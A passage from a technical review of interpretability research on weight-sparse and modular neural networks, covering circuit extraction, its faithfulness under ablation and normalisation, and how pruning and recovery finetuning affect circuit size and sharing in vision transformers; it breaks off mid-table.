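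Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, rewarded modular wiring directly. They assigned the neurons on each side of a layer to clusters before training and defined the layer's clusterability as

C = (sum of W_ij² for weights inside a cluster) ÷ (sum of all W_ij²)

A clusterability of 1 means that no connection crosses between clusters. Ordinary training produces much lower values. In an image classifier, the best division found into two clusters scored about 0.6, while a random division would score 0.5. The next experiment added a reward for high clusterability to the training loss and used four clusters.

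When classifying small photographs into ten classes, an ordinary network's circuits contained on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters, so removing them cannot account for the difference. The researchers infer that training reorganised the circuits.

However, the clusters did not become more specialised. When Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off, some were necessary for particular classes, such as trucks, but so were some arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary network. In a language model finetuned on chemistry questions, neither kind of cluster specialised by topic, and the modular version performed worse. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the same criticism of clusterability penalties and proposes competition between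 groups of neurons instead. A smaller circuit gives an auditor less to read, but switching off a cluster may still affect more than one function.

### Adding sparsity to a finished model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained language models and trained them further to make their attention sparse. Attention moves information between positions in a text. They left the weights dense, so an "edge" in their work joins two positions rather than two neurons.

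Every edge between positions *i* and *j* had a gate that opened with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where q_i and k_j are the query and key at those positions and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen ceiling. Whenever the loss was below this ceiling, the pressure for sparsity increased.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention edges still active |
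|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion weights) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

With sparsity, the circuits for several standard tasks needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 in the original.

Draye and colleagues also compared the sparse circuits with the dense ones. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. Individual edges overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that post-training reorganised the computation rather than just removing unimportant edges from the dense circuit.

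The overlap of heads is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads were compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 14 would overlap by about 10% and two random sets of 60 by about 42%. GPT-2 also trained for another 1.2 million steps. The circuit comparison used the original model rather than a finetuned dense control, so some of the reorganisation could have happened without any pressure for sparsity.

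Draye and colleagues added sparsity after pretraining and still got much smaller circuits, which weakens a simple contrast between early and late sparsity. Their training rewarded sparsity and ran long enough for the computation to be rearranged, whereas the loss in ordinary recovery finetuning doesn't reward sparse circuits. The experiment doesn't show whether functions became separate, because a model that relies on fewer heads might use each of them for more tasks.

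Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, got sparse circuits from finished models with little or no training. They approximated a dense weight matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Replacing the matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, inserts new units between W's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. For example, if nine equal weights connect three inputs to three outputs, one unit with three incoming and three outgoing edges can replace all nine. The method chooses A and B so that their product behaves like W on a sample of the model's activations.

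Circuits from different methods were compared only when the full replacements had nearly equal loss, a version of matched fidelity. Circuits from the sparse factorisation needed fewer edges than those from the alternatives to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. An exact factorisation into dense matrices did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from the sparse edges and not from factorising alone.

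When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2, small errors added up, so they finetuned the nonzero entries of A and B to correct them. They kept the zeros fixed during finetuning and extracted circuits afterwards. They report that the method remained effective. This is encouraging, but the fixed mask guaranteed that finetuning would add no edges. Also, evidence that a unit is sufficient and necessary for one task doesn't show whether it also serves another.

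An auditor could also leave the dense model unchanged and study a sparse copy. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations in both directions. The training loss favored accurate translation and predictions that matched the dense model's when computation started in one model and finished in the other.

They then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect. The bridges would be fitted to the dense model before any finetuning, so later finetuning could make the sparse copy out of date.

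### How many single weights can be described

Smaller circuits make it easier to follow how a model does one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether individual weights make sense across all kinds of text. They removed one weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model describe what those places had in common. It wrote the description as a short program that returns, for any position in a text, whether the weight should matter there.

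A good description must score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of all positions. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies, and the loss is then 0.002 above normal, the description has recovered 80% of the effect. If they restore it everywhere else instead, and the loss is 0.009 above normal, only 10% of the effect lies outside the description. The score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%, so 80%.

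| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract of the same study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the less strict test.

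The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the share of reliably described weights from 1.5% to 9.6%, which still left about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights without a reliable description. Even a reliably described weight may have more than one function, because a description can be a list of unrelated words. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test any model pruned after training, so their result doesn't show whether a pruned model would resemble the sparse models or the dense ones.

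### Removing the limit

Practitioners often make a sparse network dense again to improve its accuracy. Han and colleagues did this in 2016 with their dense-sparse-dense procedure, which removed the mask for the final stage of training. Later work dropped the first dense stage. *SPDF* (2023) pretrains language models with most weights masked, to save compute, then removes the mask for finetuning. *MediSwift* (2024) does the same with biomedical language models, starting the unmasked weights at zero. Both methods remove the mask to give the network more capacity. If the extra connections improve the network's answers, they must be part of the computation that produces them, and a circuit map from the sparse stage would leave them out.

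One step of finetuning can make almost every zero weight slightly nonzero, which turns missing edges into very weak ones. A weight's gradient is exactly zero only in special cases, such as when its input unit was never active. Adam, a very common optimiser, scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's own gradients, so its first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate.

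Merging a LoRA adapter has the same effect. Suppose a pruned layer has only two connections, one from the quote input to unit 1 with weight 2 and one from the bracket input to unit 2 with weight 3. The smallest possible adapter computes a single number, such as 0.3 × quote + 0.1 × bracket, and adds 0.1 times that number to unit 1 and 0.2 times it to unit 2.

| | From the quote input | From the bracket input |
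|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 before merging | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 1 after merging | 2.03 | 0.01 |
| Unit 2 before merging | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 2 after merging | 0.06 | 3.02 |

Both units now respond to both inputs. In a matrix where 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, a merge like this could multiply the number of edges by 1,000. Real adapters compute more than one such number, but usually far fewer than the layer has inputs, so whatever the adapter learns has to pass through those shared numbers.

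Counting nonzero weights is therefore of little use for understanding a model after its mask is released. In the example, the new connections are so weak that ablating unit 1 would still mainly affect quotes. In another model, thousands of weak connections could together implement a new function. Distinguishing these cases requires ablation or a new circuit search.

One possible compromise, based on Gao and colleagues' training rule, is to keep only the largest weights after every step of finetuning. The total number of edges could not grow, but their positions could change, so two functions that a fixed mask would keep apart could come to use the same neuron.

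### Finetuning a sparse model and measuring it again

The direct test would be to train a sparse or modular model, record which nodes each function uses, finetune it and repeat the measurement. None of the experiments on sparse and modular models described above did this. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) may come closest. It trains small dense and weight-sparse models, compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, and extracts circuits repeatedly. But it mainly studies how conclusions depend on the extraction method, and it was not designed to test whether finetuning makes separate functions share nodes.

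The indirect evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved their sparse models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, even though the number of nonzero weights was still limited. This compares separate training runs of different lengths, and larger circuits are not necessarily more entangled. Still, the result suggests that additional training can make a sparse model harder to interpret.

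Shi, Ouyang and Qian found the opposite in their small networks. With the strong penalty, the specialisation score in the deepest matrix rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000. Their penalty kept pushing unneeded weights towards zero, whereas a limit on the number of weights lets the model keep as many weights as the limit permits.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers similar, tentative evidence from a larger model, Steerling-8B, which routes much of its computation through concepts that people can read but is not weight-sparse. After further training to follow instructions, these concepts accounted for more of the model's output and matched their intended meanings better. That training kept applying the interpretability criteria, and it isn't clear why the scores improved instead of holding steady. Recovery finetuning after pruning normally has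 no such criteria.

### What each result would mean for the three views

If a model trained to be sparse kept its functions separate after finetuning under a fixed mask, that would weaken the view that finetuning mixes functions whenever sharing a neuron lowers the loss. It would not refute the version of that view in which damage from pruning causes the mixing, because a model that learned under the sparsity limit has no lost functions to restore. Testing that version would require removing some of the model's neurons before finetuning. Lasting separation would also fit the view that finetuning stays close to the original solution, and the view that pruned models are mixed because their dense originals were.

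If finetuning a model trained to be sparse, with its mask fixed, merged functions that an earlier measurement had shown to be separate, inheritance could not explain the merging. The model would also have no entangled dense solution to return to, although Gao and colleagues' models start out dense and might retain traces of that stage. This result would most strongly support the view that finetuning creates mixing, even though the mixing would be new rather than restored. Pruned models could still inherit mixing from their dense originals, and finetuning could add more.

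The functions might also merge only when the mask is released. In that case, the missing connections would be keeping them apart, and researchers could protect a readable model by finetuning it under a fixed mask. A fixed mask would do little for a model whose functions still shared neurons after pruning, because it preserves shared neurons as well as separate ones.

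## Whether an extracted circuit shows what the model computes

Finetuning can only degrade a structure that the model had beforehand. An auditor who compares circuits from before and after finetuning therefore needs the first circuit to be accurate. If the extraction method returned a tidy circuit that the model did not use, a messier circuit after finetuning would look like new entanglement even if the model's computation had not changed.

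### Small circuits that the model did not use

In the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits with the same kind of learned node mask as Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models' circuits were smaller than a dense model's at the same task loss. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

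Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful. One task was to complete a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes could do it. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There is no reason to expect the model to follow this nonsense rule, but a circuit of about 30 of its nodes followed it with more than 95% accuracy.

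Choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training, as Zhou and colleagues found when they trained masks over random weights. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and gradient descent searches among them for a set that gives the required answers. The real task needed only a third as many nodes as a rule that the model doesn't follow, so the model's own structure did help. But because the same method can find a fairly small circuit even for that rule, a small circuit is weaker evidence of what the model computes.

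The circuits for real tasks also differed from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the person's name. The pronoun circuit kept that head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head copied from responded strongly to names and barely to other words. An auditor who read only the circuit would have missed how the full model finds the name.

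Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. In one circuit, a node's value at the end of the sentence depended on whether the first person named was a woman, but in the full model its value there did not depend on the first name. A label based on the circuit would therefore have been wrong before any finetuning.

Drori's last test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the person named first. Every sentence used for extraction named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the person named first or by choosing the opposite of the gender of the person named second. Only the former works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

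Drori ran the extraction 100 times on this model, varying the starting mask and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. Those circuits implemented a rule that fitted the extraction examples but was not the rule the model used.

### How normalisation makes a few nodes look sufficient

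One cause may be normalisation, a step that rescales a model's activations to a standard overall size. If ablation makes the activations smaller, the final normalisation scales up what remains, so a weak signal from a few nodes can become a strong one.

Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the evidence for the correct word, and the rest of the network contributes an unrelated signal of size 20 at right angles to it. Normalisation divides both by their combined length. A circuit keeps two of the ten nodes and almost none of the unrelated signal:

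| | Evidence for the correct word | Unrelated signal | Divided by | Evidence after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| Circuit | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 2 | 1 | 22.4 | 0.09 |

The circuit, with a fifth of the relevant nodes, seems to do better than the full model. Its success comes mostly from removing the unrelated signal.

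For the correction in the last row, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved the numbers that its normalisation steps divided by, and used the same numbers in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, which suggests that the ordinary circuits had benefited from rescaling.

Freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits faithful. It improved their performance on same-gender sentences in a model 3,072 channels wide but worsened it in one 1,024 channels wide. Drori tuned the extraction settings once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs in a set.

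Drori's circuits may also have been more prone to this problem than those of Gao and colleagues. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which should keep activations closer to their normal size. But they also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final scores to improve its predictions, which could strengthen a weak signal too. They were unsure whether this step was justified.

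### Necessary nodes and the choice of ablation

Gao and colleagues partly answered such criticism by showing that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, which is hard to explain if the model did not use those nodes. But a node can be necessary without doing what it seems to do in the circuit. A necessity test also cannot show that a circuit for a nonsense task is spurious, because the full model already fails at that task.

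Drori also checked whether the circuits contained the nodes that mattered most to the full model. The circuits left out many of the 20 or so nodes whose ablation did the most damage. Drori suspects that some of the missing nodes act much like constants, only keeping activations in their normal range, in which case leaving them out may be harmless.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons like this in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, not information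 about a particular city.

Zero ablation could lead an auditor to overestimate entanglement. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, so it would seem to be shared by all of them. Substituting values from other inputs avoids that mistake but can hide real sharing. When Gao and colleagues substituted values from a paired prompt, they missed the part of a circuit that copied a variable's name, because both prompts in each pair used the same name.

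Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. The circuit must still work when values that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped, and when an irrelevant node is set to any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass. They argue that the weaker test is acceptable because abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That argument is reasonable for a random set of ablated nodes, but mask training searches for sets whose ablation helps performance.

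Drori blames the extraction method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The next step would be to extract more faithful circuits from sparse and dense models and compare their sizes again. If the old method understated both sizes by a similar factor, the advantage of sparse models would remain.

### Ablating in random and adversarial combinations

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems. An extraction method with enough nodes to choose from can ablate important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose an output of 1 is the sum of three contributions: 1, 5 and −5. Removing both large contributions leaves the output at 1, so they seem irrelevant, even though removing only one would change it to −4 or 6.

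The commenter's remedy is to ablate many different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, including partial ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a language model of 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's importance *g* for each token, from 0 to 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by

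m = g + (1 − g) × r

where *r* is between 0 and 1. An important subcomponent (*g* = 1) always stays intact, while an unimportant one (*g* = 0) can have any strength from zero to full. In random ablation, *r* is a random number. In adversarial ablation, an optimiser chooses the values of *r* that change the model's output most. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importance scores so that the output changes little in either case.

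Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown" to show the difference this makes. The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in three ways:

| Ablation used to find the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | below 0.0005 |
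| Random and adversarial | 150 | 0.443 |

Under ordinary ablation, the six-part circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. It consisted of two sensible pathways, which were also the strongest in the larger circuit. One carried information that the princess is female, and the other responded to the verb. The small circuit was therefore a fair summary of the main evidence for "her", but it left out the parts that suppress other predictions.

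The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" gives a six-part circuit for "his" that shares no subcomponents with the six-part circuit for "her", which suggests that the model computes the two pronouns separately. But in the larger circuits, which come from a more demanding extraction, 95 of the 150 subcomponents for "her" also appear in the circuit for "his". The smaller circuits therefore miss overlap that matters for judging entanglement.

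Adversarial ablation can also be too strict. Unused parts of a network still interfere slightly with one another, and an adversary can combine many tiny effects into a large one. The test would then reject a circuit that most researchers would accept, or make functions look entangled because of interference that hardly matters in normal use. One safeguard is to make the adversary use the same ablation for a whole batch of text, so that it cannot exploit the noise in each example separately.

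Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how strong the adversary should be. The adversary moved their model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference after 20 steps of optimisation, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. They suggest requiring a circuit to withstand the ablations people are likely to perform.

Their subcomponents can be entangled too. Some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was positive and the other when it was negative, much like the shared unit in the quote and bracket example. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this.

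### Compensation without any training

Ablation can also mislead because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part immediately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated single attention layers in language models recalling facts and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so they had not learned it from having units randomly switched off during training.

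Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution with what the model loses when that component is ablated. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating the head lowers that score by only 1.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports incomplete self-repair for many attention heads across model sizes and families. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or neuron layers to compensate for them. The final normalisation still follows those heads, so its rescaling is a likely cause.

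*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies a related ability, the recovery of language models from corrupted inputs. It tests whether recovery depends on particular attention heads by making random subsets of heads attend equally to all earlier positions. Because the text is damaged and the model starts out intact, the results do not directly show how a pruned model compensates for lost parts.

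A harmless ablation does not prove that a node is unused, because other nodes may take over its function, which is called self-repair. Self-repair can also look like mixing caused by finetuning. Suppose head 1 handles quotes and head 2 handles brackets, but head 2 can take over quotes if head 1 is missing. In the dense model, ablating head 2 affects only brackets. If pruning removes head 1, head 2 handles both, and ablating it disables both. An auditor who compared only the dense and finetuned models might attribute this change to finetuning, when pruning caused it. Measuring between pruning and finetuning would show that the change came before finetuning.

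### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits may pass even a perfect test of sufficiency. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with more than 500 interpretations of it as a set of logic gates.

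The number of possible explanations rose steeply with the width of the network. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Pruning might therefore make circuits more consistent between extractions by removing alternative routes, even if it didn't separate any functions.

Language models can also have alternative circuits. Yavuz gave three models two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Replacing the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 values changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their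 own.

These alternatives were more common when the model had only a weak preference for the correct answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 such cases, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, damage from pruning could make alternatives more common by making the model less certain.

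*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much circuits vary between extractions, using five Pythia language models and a task in which the model copies a word from an earlier sequence. It repeated the extraction with fresh examples and with words of different frequencies, then divided the number of edges two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them.

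| Model | Overlap at the same word frequency | Overlap at different word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 |

An overlap of 0.39 means two circuits of equal size have about 56% of their edges in common. But the differences seemed to have little to do with how the model worked. Edges selected for only one word frequency improved performance at other frequencies almost as much as at their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most frequencies shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

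Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected that difference. Their method can therefore distinguish at least some real changes in mechanism from variation between extractions. They did not examine individual features inside components, where two functions could still be separate or mixed.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and neuron layers, were consistent across examples of a task but largely the same for different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. The same model can therefore seem entangled when researchers compare components and modular when they compare neurons.

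### What a comparison of two uncertain circuits can show

A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a baseline from repeated extractions from the same model. If two extractions from an unchanged model have an overlap of 0.39, the same overlap between circuits extracted before and after finetuning is not evidence of change. Each model needs its own baseline, because pruning and finetuning may affect how many alternative circuits exist.

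Alternative circuits can also create the appearance of new mixing. Suppose that either of two sets of nodes is enough for each function in an unchanged model:

| Function | Sufficient circuits |
|---|---|
| Closing quotes | nodes 1 and 2, or nodes 3 and 4 |
| Closing brackets | nodes 3 and 5, or nodes 6 and 7 |

The first extraction might return nodes 1 and 2 for quotes and nodes 6 and 7 for brackets, with no overlap. A second might return nodes 3 and 4 for quotes and nodes 3 and 5 for brackets, which share node 3. If the model was finetuned between the two extractions, an auditor could conclude that finetuning merged the functions, even though node 3 may have served both from the start.

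Even if the same extraction method is used before and after finetuning, its errors may not cancel. Finetuning can change the size of activations, which changes how much normalisation helps a small circuit. Zhang used matched fidelity as a safeguard. This prevents unfair comparisons between a good circuit and a poor one, but two circuits can perform equally well while one is much less faithful.

The rule for comparing circuits also affects the result. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. Their top ten attention heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. Comparisons of circuit size were more consistent, since repeated extractions ranked several training conditions in the same order. Size may therefore be a more reliable measure of change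 than overlap, but it does not show whether two functions share nodes.

Ablating a node in the full model gives evidence that does not depend on finding the right circuit. If replacing one node's values with realistic alternatives hurts performance only on quotes before finetuning, but on both quotes and brackets afterwards, the model has probably come to depend on that node for both. A lack of damage is weaker evidence that the computations are separate, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

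The most serious error for the three views of recovery finetuning would be to miss computation that functions share in the pruned model. If circuit extraction missed this sharing before finetuning but detected it afterwards, finetuning would seem to have rebuilt entanglement that pruning had actually left in place. If extraction missed it both times, the functions would seem to have stayed separate even though they shared computation throughout.

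## How much change comes from finetuning and how much from pruning

Comparing a pruned and finetuned model with the dense original mixes the effects of pruning and finetuning. Zhang separated them with a finetuned dense control, an unpruned model given the same finetuning as the pruned ones. The study covers only image classifiers, but it is the most detailed evidence on this point.

An earlier version of Zhang's study had no such control, and its results show why one is needed. It extracted circuits for 100 classes of image and reported what share of the model's nodes they used:

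| Model | Nodes in an average circuit |
|---|---|
| Dense, not finetuned | 29.0% |
| 10% of weights pruned, finetuned | 36.4% |
| 30% pruned, finetuned | 36.4% |
| 50% pruned, finetuned | 37.8% |
| 70% pruned, finetuned | 41.6% |

Zhang concluded at the time that pruning spreads computation over more nodes, but finetuning is a likelier cause of the first jump. Of the 12.6-point increase, 7.4 points appeared between the dense model and the model with only 10% of its weights removed, and tripling the amount of pruning from there added nothing. The 10% model's circuits were also more accurate than the dense model's (92.3% compared with 89.1%), so part of the increase may have come from a difference in fidelity. The later version of the study addresses both problems.

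### Two epochs of recovery, with and without pruning

Zhang's main model, DeiT-III, is a vision transformer with about 85 million weights. It cuts a photograph into 196 patches, processes them in 12 blocks together with an extra "class token", and assigns the photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned it with Wanda, mostly to 70% or 90% sparsity, and finetuned it for two epochs with the mask fixed. The finetuning used labels for some of the pruned models and distillation from the dense model for others.

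The control for the first group is the dense model finetuned on labels for two epochs. Distillation needs no separate control, because a dense model trained to match its own outputs already matches them.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer as the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 100% |
| Dense, finetuned on labels | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| 70% sparse, finetuned on labels | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| 90% sparse, finetuned on labels | 61.5% | 65.1% |

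Pruning to 70% and finetuning together lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. In the control, finetuning alone lowered it by 2.1 points and changed the model's answer on a tenth of the images, nearly as many as pruning and finetuning together. The effect of finetuning on accuracy varied between classes with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, similar to the 5.7 points for the further effect of pruning to 70%. About half of this variation is noise, since Zhang had only 50 test images per class.

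### Wiring that splits more cleanly

Pruning clearly changed the wiring. Zhang divided each block's feedforward layers into 12 groups and measured how far the normalised cut fell below that of shuffled copies. This modularity gap was 0.27 in both the dense model and the finetuned control. In pruned models that recovered on labels, it rose to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Recovery by distillation gave nearly the same results (0.55 and 1.03).

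Zhang also made copies that kept the pruning pattern but shuffled the surviving weights. The modularity gap between the pruned networks and these copies was about 0.33 at every sparsity from 10% to 70%. So the extra modularity at 70% comes from which connections pruning kept, not from the sizes finetuning gave them. At 90% the gap was 0.48 because the sizes contributed too.

Some of the improvement may come from small fragments. Groups with less than 1% of a block's nodes made up 20% of the groups in the dense model and about 40% in the pruned ones, but together they never held more than 1.5% of the nodes. A fragment with few outside connections lowers the normalised cut even if the rest of the block is as tangled as before.

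### Circuits compared at equal fidelity

To see whether the computation had also become more modular, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes in each of the main models, choosing from 74,160 possible nodes. Zhang trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decision on whether an image belonged to the class, rather than the correct label, because circuits trained on labels can learn rules that the model does not use. In one test, label-trained circuits learned to treat an unrelated class as the target with 92.9% accuracy, much like Drori's circuits for a nonsense rule. Zhang also kept normalisation from amplifying activations more than it does in the full model, to limit how much it could help the circuits.

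Matched fidelity requires a fair measure of how well a circuit reproduces its model. Plain agreement is misleading for a damaged model that rarely recognises a class. If a model answers "bus" for 10 of 100 images and its circuit never does, the two agree on 90 images although the circuit has learned nothing. Zhang therefore used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

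In the example, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang set the target at the highest κ that every model's circuit could reach, then took the smallest circuit in each model that reached it. The average target was 0.69.

Dense circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. The table shows the differences from the dense model. Zhang matched fidelity within groups of models, so figures from different groups are not exactly comparable.

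| Model, finetuned on labels | Difference in circuit size (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | +0.24 | 0.01 to 0.49 |
| 70% sparse, Wanda | +0.83 | 0.59 to 1.06 |
| 70% sparse, magnitude pruning | +2.12 | 1.83 to 2.42 |
| 90% sparse, Wanda | +0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

A typical dense circuit has about 11,100 nodes. Finetuning alone added about 180, and Wanda pruning to 70% added about 430 more (0.58 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.89). Pruning accounts for about 70% of the increase, but the whole increase is only a twentieth of the circuit. The choice of pruning rule mattered more than finetuning did. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits more than twice as much as Wanda did, although the two models had almost the same accuracy.

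The pruned circuits contain fewer weights than the dense circuits, roughly a third as many at 70% sparsity, because the pruned model has fewer weights left. They make up a slightly larger share of the pruned model's remaining weights than the dense circuits do of the dense model's weights. An auditor would have fewer connections to trace but would still have to explain at least as many nodes.

This small effect depends on how the researcher extracts the circuits. The distilled 90% model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when Zhang trained the masks on all the images of a class before the other images, but 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In a second model, DeiT-B, pruned circuits were larger on average, but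 Zhang extracted circuits for only 20 classes. Zhang found no reliable reduction in circuit size in any of these checks, and that conclusion is safer than the exact size of the increase.

### Sharing between classes

Zhang measured sharing by the size of the shared core, the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits. In the dense model, this core made up 2.66% of all nodes, or about 18% of an average circuit. Random circuits of the same size would have shared 0.19% of the nodes.

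Finetuning the dense model did not measurably change the core's share of the circuit. At 70% sparsity, the share rose by 0.4 points after distillation and 0.7 points after finetuning on labels, but both intervals included zero. At 90%, it rose by about 2 points, or 11% of its original value, and the intervals were above zero. The increase at 90% was smaller in DeiT-B and could have been due to chance.

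Zhang also checked whether pruning separated unrelated classes. Circuits for classes in the same group, such as two birds, overlapped slightly more than circuits for classes in different groups, and pruning barely changed the difference.

These results do not fit the idea that pruning and recovery together make functions more separate. They give the capacity argument weak support at 90%, where a shortage of parts should force the most sharing. But that model also misclassifies more than a third of the images, so few people would choose to use or audit it. Image classes are also unusual functions because it makes sense for them to share nodes. A bus and a tractor both have wheels, so a node that detects wheels should appear in both circuits. Such a node counts toward the core in the same way as one that combines two unrelated features.

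Zhang's data also cannot show whether the same nodes served a class before and after. Two extractions from one model, with the images in the same order, gave circuits of equal size, but their overlap was only 0.65 (shared nodes divided by nodes in either circuit). Zhang therefore compared sizes and shares, not which nodes the circuits contained.

### Why the circuits grew

The earlier version of the study proposed that circuits are larger because pruning spreads the information about each class over more neurons. An appendix to the later version tests this with sparse probes, which are simple classifiers used to recognise one class from the activity of a few neurons. Zhang used half of the images to choose the most informative neurons and the other half to score the probes. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures are for the first half of the network.

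| Model | Best single neuron | Best eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
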